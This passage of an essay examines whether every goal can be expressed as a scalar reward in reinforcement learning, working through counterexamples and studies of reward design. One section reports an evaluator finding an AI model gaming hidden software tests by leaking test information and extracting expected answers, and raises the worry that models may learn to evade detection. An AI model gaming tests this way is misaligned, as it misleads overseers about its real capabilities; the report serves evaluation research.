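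We can also sometimes compare choices when we can't compare the values they involve. The blog post *understanding incomparability versus incommensurability* quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of a state policy of proportional punishment, which does more for the state's political legitimacy than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. We can accept this even if justice and mercy have no common measure. The theorem's preference relation ranks histories, not virtues, so incommensurable virtues are a problem for the theorem only if they make some histories incomparable.

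The usual reply is that a goal has to settle choices. At two in the morning, the kitchen robot either scrubs the pan or leaves it, and a goal that can't compare a clean pan with a quiet night doesn't seem to help it choose. A reader's comment on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues more generally that an agent will be permanently indecisive if every action trades off two incommensurable goods.

But an agent can act without a complete ranking. It can rule out any option that is worse than another available one and choose freely among the rest. This rule has a well-known danger. Suppose a woman can't compare a career as a judge with one as a nurse. She gives up a judge's post for a nurse's, and then gives that up for the same judge's post with a slightly lower salary. Each swap is permissible, but she ends up with a worse job than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse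 than an option she has already turned down, as long as she remembers those options. Incomplete preferences therefore don't force her into indecision or loss, though they may require her choices to depend on her history.

The reply shows that an agent needs some rule for acting, but a designer may have invented part of the ranking, so the goal itself may not have contained a complete one.

This can happen without anyone noticing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting human preference data for training AI systems, in which people must choose one of two answers and can't report that the two are incomparable. The data then look complete even if the people's preferences weren't. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the agent has this problem too, because a system built to optimize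 several objectives can't identify options as incommensurable.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things violate completeness. Evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. They conclude that survival, the ultimate goal of an organism, is a standard to meet and not a quantity to maximize, so that it "admits no complete preference ordering". This doesn't follow, because a standard still ranks every outcome, with all those that meet it tied above all those that fail. A grasshopper also never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass, so the example is better evidence that evolution has no overall ranking of species than that any creature's own goal is incomplete.

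### Relaxing continuity and independence

Continuity fails when an outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose a robot's owners think any plan with a chance of a house fire, however small, is worse than every plan with no such chance, so there is no break-even point. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that representing such preferences requires a utility made of two numbers. The first is −1 if there is a fire and 0 otherwise, and the second covers everything else. The robot compares plans by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Much of the standard theory still holds. Under a mild condition on discounting, there is still a policy that makes no random choices and is best from every starting point.

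Shakerinava and colleagues concede that this approach suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. Almost anything a robot does near a stove carries some risk of fire, so owners who held this view would have to accept a filthy kitchen for even a tiny reduction in risk. A single number may also be enough in a particular house. If any two plans with different fire risks differ by at least 10 percentage points, and everything else is worth between 0 and 10, a penalty of 1,000 for a fire ranks the plans in the same order as the owners would.

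*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps the independence axiom but applies it only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Under the original axiom, a robot that finds two routes equally good must find a coin toss between them equally good too, but under the narrower one it may prefer the coin toss. The entropy bonus, a common engineering practice that gives an agent extra reward for keeping its choices varied, violates the original axiom but is consistent with the narrower one. The narrower axiom therefore allows the diversity of behaviour that Littman thought a cumulative reward couldn't capture.

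Hamidi and Deacon expect independence to fail for animals, because drives such as hunger keep the body within limits. A limit alone doesn't break the axiom, since a utility can assign 0 to every history in which the animal dies. But in their example, an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget, so the limit applies to a probability rather than to any single history. The same is true for the couple who will return a robot if it wakes the baby on more than one night in a hundred.

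## Goals for which no suitable reward exists

One goal without a suitable reward is enough to refute the claim that every goal has one. Researchers have found several, most of them simple enough to check by hand. Some of these goals have a suitable reward once the agent can remember more. No amount of memory helps with the others, so a defender of the hypothesis has to argue that they aren't proper goals.

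### One red cup and one blue cup

Alice asks Bob to lay two places at a table. Bob goes to the left place, then the right, and puts either a red cup or a blue cup at each. Alice wants one cup of each colour and doesn't mind which goes where. Abel and colleagues present this goal abstractly, as a task in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states.

A goal here is a set of acceptable policies. Bob has four policies that don't use chance, and Alice accepts two of them, red-blue and blue-red. A reward is a number that depends only on the place and the cup. It fits the goal if the two acceptable policies have equal returns and the other two have lower returns.

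Suppose Alice gives 3 for a red cup on the left, 1 for a blue cup on the left, 2 for a red cup on the right and 4 for a blue cup on the right. Red-blue earns 7, which is the highest return. But blue-red earns only 3, while red-red and blue-blue earn 5 each. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the two acceptable policies together use each combination of place and cup exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If $V$ is the return of a policy, then

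$$V(\text{red-blue}) + V(\text{blue-red}) = V(\text{red-red}) + V(\text{blue-blue}).$$

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the other two. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks every reward on the right by the same factor.

This argument assumes that Bob's choice of cup doesn't affect where he goes next. Abel and colleagues give a more general argument. If red-blue and blue-red are both optimal, then either colour must be an optimal choice at either place, so two red cups must be optimal too. They conclude that changing the discount factor, or how actions lead from one state to another, would not make the goal expressible.

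Larger tasks can have the same problem. In one example from Abel and colleagues, a robot must go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A clockwise step is right only if the robot was already going clockwise, and its current square doesn't show which way it was going.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes which sets of policies a Markov reward can single out as the best from every state. Such a set must be definable by a list of permitted actions for each state, with every combination of permitted actions acceptable. Alice permits both colours at both places but not every combination, so no Markov reward can single out her acceptable policies as the best from every state.

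Whether a suitable reward exists also depends on how closely the reward has to fit the goal. Suppose Alice objects only to two blue cups. No reward makes the other three policies equally good and the blue-blue policy worse. But if she lets the acceptable policies differ in value, she can give a reward of 1 for each red cup and 0 for each blue one. Red-red then earns 2, the mixed pairs earn 1, and blue-blue earns 0. Her original goal has no suitable reward even under this looser standard.

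To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. A program compared each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state, then either found rewards that satisfied all the resulting inequalities or determined that none exist. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the cups example isn't an isolated case. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But the experiment doesn't show how often people's goals fail, because few people want a random set of policies.

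The usual reply is to add memory to the state. If Bob can see the left cup when he reaches the right place, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for choosing the other colour. The original goal violates the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, who cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the problem with a simple method for constructing a richer state.

Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply. They ask what Alice can express in an environment whose states are already chosen, and adding memory changes the environment. The cups example therefore refutes the strict reading when the place is the only state, but it doesn't refute the claim that a suitable reward exists for some workable set of states. How workable a set with memory is depends on the task. With two cups, Bob has to remember one colour, but with ten places that must all have different colours, he has to remember which of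 ten colours he has used, and there are 1,024 possible sets.

### A room Bob never enters

Abel and colleagues describe another case that memory can't fix. Suppose Alice wants Bob to stay in the hall, and also wants it to be true that he would wipe his feet if he were ever in the kitchen. If Bob always stays in the hall, his policy for the kitchen never affects what he does. A Bob who would wipe his feet and a Bob who wouldn't have the same history, so any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives them the same return.

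Bowling and colleagues exclude this goal before applying their axioms, because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce. Two policies that always produce the same history are therefore equally good by definition.

We do care about what people would do in situations they may never face. A hospital wants nurses who would act sensibly in a fire, although most of them will never see one, because a fire could happen. Similarly, if Bob has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping into the kitchen, the two policies no longer produce the same histories, and a penalty for dirty feet ranks them correctly. The counterexample works only if Bob can never enter the kitchen, and few practical goals depend on what someone would do in a situation that can't occur.

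### A limit on an average

Szepesvári's counterexample in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* is harder to dismiss. It has two states, left and right, which we can picture as the banks of a river. A delivery robot starts the day on the left bank with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. Its owner keeps two scores, one for deliveries and one for residents' goodwill.

| Where the robot starts | What it does | Deliveries | Goodwill |
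|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Crosses | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Stays (its only option) | 1 | 1 |

The goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, on average, while keeping average goodwill at zero or above. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. If the robot stays on the left with probability $p$, the averages are

$$\text{deliveries} = 0.8(1-p) + 0.2, \qquad \text{goodwill} = 0.2 - 0.8(1-p).$$

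Goodwill is at least zero only if $p$ is at least 0.75. Deliveries fall as $p$ rises, so the best policy is to stay 75 percent of the time, which gives 0.4 deliveries and a goodwill of 0. A robot that never randomizes does worse. If it always stays, it makes only 0.2 deliveries, and if it always crosses, its goodwill is −0.6.

The owner might try to merge the scores into one reward by adding λ times the goodwill to the deliveries. On the left, crossing is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The robot should always cross if λ is below 1 and always stay if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, both choices are worth the same, so the robot may stay 75 percent of the time, but it may also cross every day and break the limit. Szepesvári calls the hope that the right weight will solve such problems "the scalarization fallacy".

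No other single reward works either, because none can make a randomized policy the only best one. Memory doesn't help, because the robot has no past to remember. When λ is 1, all policies are equally good, just as they are when the reward is always zero, so the defender can say only that the right policy is among the best.

### Is it a rational goal?

Bowling and colleagues reply that goals with such limits can violate independence and continuity. Their example is different, but the delivery robot also illustrates the point. Suppose the owner compares crossing for certain with staying for certain. Staying keeps within the goodwill limit and crossing doesn't, so staying is better. Now suppose each option happens only if a fair coin lands heads, and the robot starts on the right bank if it lands tails. With staying, the robot averages half a delivery and half a point of goodwill. With crossing,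 it averages one delivery and a goodwill of 0, which is within the limit, so crossing is now better. Adding the same chance of starting on the right to both options has reversed the owner's preference, which independence forbids.

Continuity requires some lottery between crossing and starting on the right to be exactly as good as staying, but none is. Such a lottery always gives one delivery. It is better than staying when the chance of starting on the right is at least one half, and worse when the chance is lower.

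Because of these violations, what the robot should do on the left bank depends on how likely it was to start on the right. If the probability of starting on the left were 0.5, the robot could cross from there every time, but if it were 0.9, the robot would have to stay about 89 percent of the time. If there is only one morning, it is hard to see why a friendly welcome that never happened on the right bank should excuse annoying people on the left.

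The limit makes more sense over many mornings. In ten mornings, the robot starts on the right about twice and earns two points of goodwill, which it can use to cross on two of the other eight. A robot that tracks its balance doesn't need to randomize, because it can cross whenever it has a point. A single reward can then express the goal, with 1 for each delivery and a large penalty for letting the balance fall below zero. This limits actual rather than average goodwill, but it may be what the owner wanted.

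Sometimes, though, a person does want to limit a probability. Suppose a regulator allows a factory a one-in-a-thousand chance of a chemical spill each year and wants it to produce as much as it can within that limit. A spill either happens or doesn't, so the factory can't save up fractions of one. If the regulator fines it for each spill, the factory weighs the fine against the extra output, and how much risk it takes depends on its profits. If the factory, like Szepesvári's robot, has one safe method and one risky one, no fine makes the right mixture of the two the only best policy.

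Bowling and colleagues can accept all this, since their theorem covers only goals that satisfy the axioms. But anyone who uses that reply to defend the word "all" makes the hypothesis true by definition. If only rankings that satisfy the axioms count as goals, no example could show a goal without a suitable reward. Sutton's sentence is about what "we mean" by goals, and most of us would say that the regulator has one. She can state it, check whether a factory's safety plan meets it and choose between plans accordingly.

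There can be good reasons to narrow a word's meaning. Zoologists stopped calling whales fish because whales differ from fish in many important ways. Similarly, there are reasons to accept independence apart from any wish to save the hypothesis. The owner who violates independence wants the robot to cross on a quarter of its mornings on the left, but if she applies the same limit afresh on one of those mornings, she has to forbid the crossing, which conflicts with her plan. She can avoid the conflict by sticking to the plan, as people do with budgets, so the violation makes her goal awkward to pursue but doesn't show that she has no goal.

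The narrower definition also weakens the argument that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. If limits on probabilities aren't goals, a system could achieve every goal and still be unable to do what the regulator asks.

Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is restrictive for problems with such limits, but that methods designed for a single reward can still help solve them. He proposes training the robot on the merged reward while continually adjusting the weight λ, raising it when goodwill is below the limit and lowering it when goodwill is above. λ has to change much faster than the policy. In his simulation of an even simpler problem, the policy then settled on the right mixture, but when he reversed the speeds, it kept swinging between the two extremes. He says he hasn't seen a complete analysis of the method.

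The robot receives a single number at every step of this training, but the formula for that number keeps changing, so the method doesn't provide the fixed reward that the strict reading requires. It still supports the methodological reading, and Szepesvári uses the method to defend his advice to understand simple problems first.

### Two flatmates and a coin

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) claimed in its abstract to disprove the hypothesis. In the abstract of the later version, Skalse and Abate make the more limited claim that scalar Markov rewards can't express most multi-objective, risk-averse or modal tasks.

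Skalse and Abate treat a goal as a ranking of all policies, including the bad ones. They reason that nobody finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to correctly rank whichever imperfect policies training produces. They also keep the states and the discount factor fixed. These conditions are much stricter than requiring only that a reward make one chosen policy optimal.

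Some tasks with several objectives have no suitable reward. Suppose two flatmates share a kitchen robot, and one cares only about cleanliness while the other cares only about quiet. They agree to judge the robot's policy by the lower of its two average scores, so that neither of them does too badly. Vigorous cleaning scores 8 for cleanliness and 2 for quiet, and gentle cleaning scores 2 and 8, so the two policies tie at 2. If the robot tosses a coin each night to choose between them, both averages are 5, so the flatmates prefer the coin toss. But any single reward that gives the two policies equal returns also gives the coin toss that same return, so no single reward can match the flatmates' ranking.

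Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can express a goal that depends on several expected scores, then a weighted sum of the rewards that define those scores can express it too. This rules out ranking policies by their worst score, by the number of targets they reach, or by one score with another as a tie-breaker. It also rules out maximizing one score subject to a minimum for another. Exceptions exist in special cases, such as when the same score is always the lowest.

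They compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi supposed that a group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The flatmates' ranking violates independence, since mixing two equally good policies produces a better one. A defender can again say that it isn't a rational goal, because on any particular night the coin gives one flatmate a 2. But the flatmates may value the coin because it gives each of them an equal chance, and people often draw lots for this reason when they can't share something.

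A better reply is that a night when the robot cleaned noisily after a fair toss differs from a night when it favoured one flatmate. If the history records the toss, the flatmates can assign these nights different utilities and still satisfy independence. The reward must then depend on how the robot made its choice as well as on what it did. This reply preserves the hypothesis without denying that the flatmates have a goal, but someone who can always redescribe outcomes this way can accommodate almost any choice.

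### Caution about risk

One possible reply to Littman's objection that cumulative reward can't capture risk aversion is that a courier's reward is her satisfaction rather than the money she earns. Suppose her satisfaction is the square root of her earnings for the day. If she has earned nothing yet, a €16 fee is worth 4 to her. If she has already earned €9, the same fee brings her total to €25 and raises her satisfaction from 3 to 5, so it is worth only 2. The reward for a delivery depends on what she has already earned, so it isn't Markov unless her running total is part of the state.

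Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank every possible infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. A square root is not such a change, and neither are the other standard formulas economists use for risk aversion.

The proof uses sequences with only two kinds of step. Choosing which kind occurs at each point makes it possible to divide the total discounted weight between them in any proportion, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. This produces many ties between sequences, and two rewards that agree on all the ties can differ only in very limited ways.

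The theorem covers every sequence that can be written down, including those the environment makes impossible. If the courier could reach each state in only one way, her past could be read off from the state, and a Markov reward could express her satisfaction. Skalse and Abate accept this but note that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not have the same effect in another environment.

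The simplest solution is to let the agent see its running total. Abel and Ho mention recent work in which agents carry such a total, called a "stock", and can then pursue goals such as keeping a return within a certain range. The courier's goal is therefore a counterexample only for an agent that can't see what it has earned.

Another way to model caution is to subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the two first rewards are equally likely and the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0. Choosing the opposite is better when the penalty is more than 2 per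 unit of variance. Bowling and colleagues say that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

That works for the best policy but not for the whole ranking, because a large enough penalty for variance also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is 4 per unit of variance and the agent is offered a free ticket with an even chance of winning 1. The ticket scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and having nothing scores 0, so the agent would refuse the ticket even though it couldn't lose anything by accepting. Here the goal itself seems flawed. Someone careful with money has no reason to throw the ticket away, and would probably drop the formula once she saw what it implied.

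### Being able to turn back

A modal task depends on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent must always be able to return to its starting point, though it never has to go back.

Suppose Alice gives Bob this instruction in a house where the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes in. She can express it with a penalty for entering the cellar. In the house next door, the cellar is safe but the attic door locks, so the same reward would keep Bob out of the cellar but not the attic. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a matching reward in any one environment, but that no single reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for the kinds of task they studied. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward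 that suits both.

A defender can reply that Sutton never claimed one reward must work everywhere. Skalse and Abate answer that, to write a separate reward for each house, Alice would have to list every place from which Bob can get back. That defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to give an agent a task in an environment that nobody has mapped.

They also suggest a way around the problem. While Bob explores, he can learn to estimate how easily he could return from each place, and his reward can depend on this estimate. They only outline this method and haven't tested it. If it works, Bob still maximizes a single number, which adjusts to each house as he learns about it. The modal case would then refute only the version of the strict reading where the reward can't depend on what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

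Modal goals also fall outside the definition that Bowling and colleagues use. Two women who each spend the day at home because they like it there may have exactly the same history, even if one of them doesn't know that her front door is locked. If we care which of them was free to leave, a ranking of their histories can't express that. Adding the lock to the history solves this only if somebody observes the lock.

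### Must an agent that chooses have a single reward?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. They were replying to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors regarded problems with several objectives as special cases, which a solution to the general problem of maximizing cumulative reward would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues think the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry, and a method that works for vectors therefore works for single rewards too.

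A list of rewards can express more than a single reward can. If Alice counts red cups and blue cups separately and requires at least one of each, then Bob's acceptable policies are exactly the two she wants, and he doesn't need memory. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that requiring a minimum return on each of several Markov rewards can single out strictly more sets of policies than one Markov reward can.

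Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose the kitchen robot has a third routine that scores 4 for cleanliness and 4 for quiet every night, and that a couple prefer it to both vigorous and gentle cleaning. No weighted sum with positive weights ranks it first. With equal weights of 1, it scores 8 and the other two score 10 each, and shifting weight toward either objective increases the lead of one of the other two. But the couple could reward the robot each night with the lower of its two scores, which would be 4 for the compromise and 2 for the others. That reward is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general.

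A common reply to Vamplew and colleagues is that any agent that chooses must trade off its objectives somehow. They accept this, and describe the agent as maximizing a utility that captures the trade-offs it should make. But its rule for choosing doesn't have to be an expected sum of rewards. The regulator who limits the chance of a spill and the flatmates who judge the robot by its lower average score both have definite rules for choosing between policies, although no single reward reproduces their choices unless we redescribe the outcomes.

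They also argue that learning from separate scores helps an agent adapt when priorities change. Suppose the baby grows up and the couple no longer care much about noise. A robot that has learned separate estimates for cleanliness and noise can change the weights and adapt almost at once. A robot that received only the total can't do this as easily, because a reward of 3 might have been 5 for cleanliness minus 2 for noise, or 4 minus 1. This is a good reason to give an agent separate scores, but it doesn't show that either of the couple's goals lacked a suitable reward. A robot with a single reward could also learn to predict noise from its microphone, although nobody would have told it that noise was worth predicting.

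Vamplew and colleagues agree that an agent with a scalar reward could learn, imitate others and develop a language. They doubt that it would acquire more sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading someone to do something without losing their trust. This example is weak, because an agent that will need the person's help again has a reason to keep their trust, even if it is rewarded only for getting that help.

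They also argue that pain and hunger can't share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. Hamidi and Deacon reject the reward hypothesis on other grounds, but they don't think having several drives is enough to refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. For example, an animal's state might include how long ago it last ate, so that food earns more reward when the animal is hungry.

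The table leaves out the descriptive reading, because none of these cases depends on how people or animals in fact make choices.

| Case | Reading refuted | Reading left standing |
|---|---|---|
| One cup of each colour | Strict, if the place is the only state | Trivial, with a history-based reward; conditional; methodological, if Bob can see the first cup |
| Behaviour in a room Bob never enters | Strict, if any set of policies counts as a goal, even with a history-based reward | Conditional, which compares policies only by their histories |
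| A limit on average goodwill | Strict, even with a history-based reward | Conditional, since the goal violates independence and continuity; methodological, with a weight that changes during training |
| The lower of two average scores | Strict, unless the outcomes include how the robot chose | Conditional, since the ranking violates independence |
| Satisfaction that grows more slowly than earnings | Strict, if the state leaves out earnings so far | Trivial; conditional; methodological, with a running total |
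| A large penalty for variance | Strict, for the whole ranking | Conditional, since the ranking violates independence |
| Always being able to return | Strict, if one fixed reward must work in every environment | Strict, within one known environment; methodological, if the agent can learn what is possible |
| Priorities that change | None | All, though it favours separate scores as a way to build agents |

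## Evidence from artificial agents, reward designers, people and brains

Whether a goal has a matching reward is a mathematical question once the goals and rewards are defined, so no experiment can show that a goal lacks one. But experiments with agents and designers can test the methodological reading, which claims that treating goals as rewards helps people build agents. The descriptive reading claims that people and animals maximize something like a scalar reward, so evidence about their choices and brains can support or weaken it.

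### An agent that needs a different reward

Giving an agent the designer's goal as its reward can work badly, even when the designer knows exactly what she wants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an example. The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps it fed for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, but at every later step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. The designer's goal, which the paper calls fitness, is for the agent to be fed for as many steps as possible in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking matters only because it lets the agent eat.

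The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and adjusts one estimate after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They were looking for

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}[F(h)],$$

where $h$ is the history that the agent produces while it learns from the reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The average covers the different places where the food and water might be. This was the best reward they found:

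| Condition | Fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many rewards produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of them penalized thirst. The penalty had to be small, and the best size was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent avoided it but ate too little.

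A penalty for thirst helps the agent learn because drinking ends the penalty at once. If only eating earns a reward, the agent gets nothing until it has found the water, drunk, crossed the grid and eaten before its thirst returns. Q-learning then carries the effect of that meal back roughly one step at a time, so the agent learns from its first meal to eat when it is already at the food, but needs many more trips to learn that drinking is worthwhile.

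Two rewards that express the same goal can train very different agents. The simplest rewards in the search gave a positive number for each fed step and 0 for each hungry one, while others could give a negative number for hungry steps. In Alice's maze, adding a constant to every reward could change the best plan because Bob could choose when to leave. Here every life has the same length, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Yet the best of the simplest rewards did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent explored too little. Its estimates all start close to zero, so a reward of 0 for hungry steps doesn't push it to try new actions, whereas a negative reward soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries those next.

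An agent that could work out the best policy in advance wouldn't need any of this help, and fitness would be as good a reward as any other. The experiment is therefore compatible with the existence of a matching reward, since the fitness column of the table is one. But it counts against a simple version of the methodological reading, in which the designer writes down her goal as a reward and leaves the rest to the agent. It supports a more flexible version, in which she looks for whatever reward produces the behaviour she wants. However, Singh and colleagues could find such a reward only by simulating lifetimes with every candidate, which someone with one real robot can't do.

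### High scores without the work

Programmers often score an AI system automatically, for example by running hidden tests on the code it writes. The system can sometimes raise its score without achieving the programmers' goal.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found many such cases when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

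The results depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours for the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

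A better score than "passes the tests" is easy to describe. It gives 1 for completing the task by permitted means and 0 otherwise. The case therefore shows that the score was badly chosen, not that no good score exists. METR's usual rule comes close to the better score, but METR can mark down only the cheating it detects. If a developer trained a model on that rule, undetected cheating would earn as much as honest work. METR also worries that if future models misbehave much less often, they may simply have learned to evade detection. A reward can match the goal exactly even though nobody can compute it reliably, which is a problem for the methodological reading.

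These were tests, not training, so they don't show which rewards gave the model its habits. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Singh and colleagues used a computer to search for rewards, but people usually design them by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward that way. They then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward for the hungry and thirsty agent. Each person had an hour to choose the reward's four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. The aim was again to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible,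 this time in episodes of 200 steps.

A reward of 1 for each fed step and 0 for every other step expresses the goal, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 16 of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to express the goal in at least some grid layouts. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

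One participant's reasoning shows what went wrong. This person judged that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. They therefore assigned rewards of 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

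Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps before thirst stops it. It earns 1 per step during that time instead of 0.3, a gain of about 7. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning −1 per step instead of 0.3, and loses 11.7 over the nine steps, so the trip isn't worth making.

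The participant had asked how good each condition was, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. According to Booth and colleagues, 83 percent of the experts weighed the conditions this way, and only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. Sutton's statement of the hypothesis is about a cumulative sum, but experts who had studied that sum still tended to treat a reward as a score for the present moment. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained people made the same mistake when they taught an agent by giving it feedback.

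Almost all the experts also rewarded something other than being fed, although the task didn't require it. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want, not the way of achieving it, but Booth and colleagues point out that their own textbook departs from this advice in an example where the agent earns a bonus for exploring.

The second problem was overfitting, which here means choosing a reward that suits one learning algorithm but works badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easiest layout. They retrained standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the participants, a rejected reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for a total of about 138,000 steps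 over 5,000 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for the chosen one.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who could win a bonus if the agent trained with their own reward, algorithm and settings did well, and so had no reason to look for a reward that worked with every algorithm. Simulations give clearer evidence of the problem. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the agent did with each, then changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the agent's estimates, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the discount factor had a similar effect, but that is less surprising because the discount factor, unlike the learning rate, is part of what specifies the goal.

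The study was limited to one small artificial task, and all but one of its participants were students. Professional engineers might do better, though they face harder tasks, and few of their goals have an agreed measure of success. The results weaken the claim that people can easily write down the reward they need.

They also support inverse reward design, in which the program treats the designer's reward as evidence about what she wants rather than a complete statement of it. If the four numbers worked in neighbouring corners, the program can infer that she wanted the behaviour they produced there, without assuming that she wants an agent in a larger world to drink forever.

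### Games that people invent

People left to themselves set stranger goals than engineers, who tend to choose goals that their algorithms can handle. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who parked in every space of a supermarket car park, and they wanted to know whether rewards can capture goals of that kind. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects and asked them to invent a game for one player. They then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs that compute a score from a record of what the player did.

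A program for throwing a ball into a bin might check for a moment when the player holds the ball, then a period when it is moving through the air, then a moment when it is in the bin. The reward depends on this history because the final state could be the same if the player had simply put the ball in the bin. To compute the reward, Davidson and colleagues turned each program into a machine that tracks how far the player has got. If the agent can see the machine's current state, the reward can be Markov. The parking goal works in the same way, since the driver needs only a list of the spaces he has already used.

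Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of structure in the programs, and the five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences. But half of the 126 appeared only once, including parts of a game in which the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything. People seem to build new goals by recombining familiar pieces and occasionally adding an unusual one.

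The researchers also wrote a program that generates new games in the same language. A hundred other people rated the generated games as humanlike as the real ones, provided that the generated games had the same broad features as a participant's game. Generated games of an entirely new type scored more than a point lower on a five-point scale. So the language of scoring programs can express new goals that people recognize, at least when those goals are close to the ones it was designed for.

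This is good evidence that rewards can describe varied human goals compactly, which the methodological reading depends on. It is poor evidence that every human goal has a reward, because the instructions required a scoring system and because Davidson and colleagues left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complicated to model. They defend requiring a scoring system by arguing that "any arbitrary goal can be scored by rewarding the achievement of the goal", which is the trivial reading. A point for success gives no way to compare two failures, or a likely small success with an unlikely large one.

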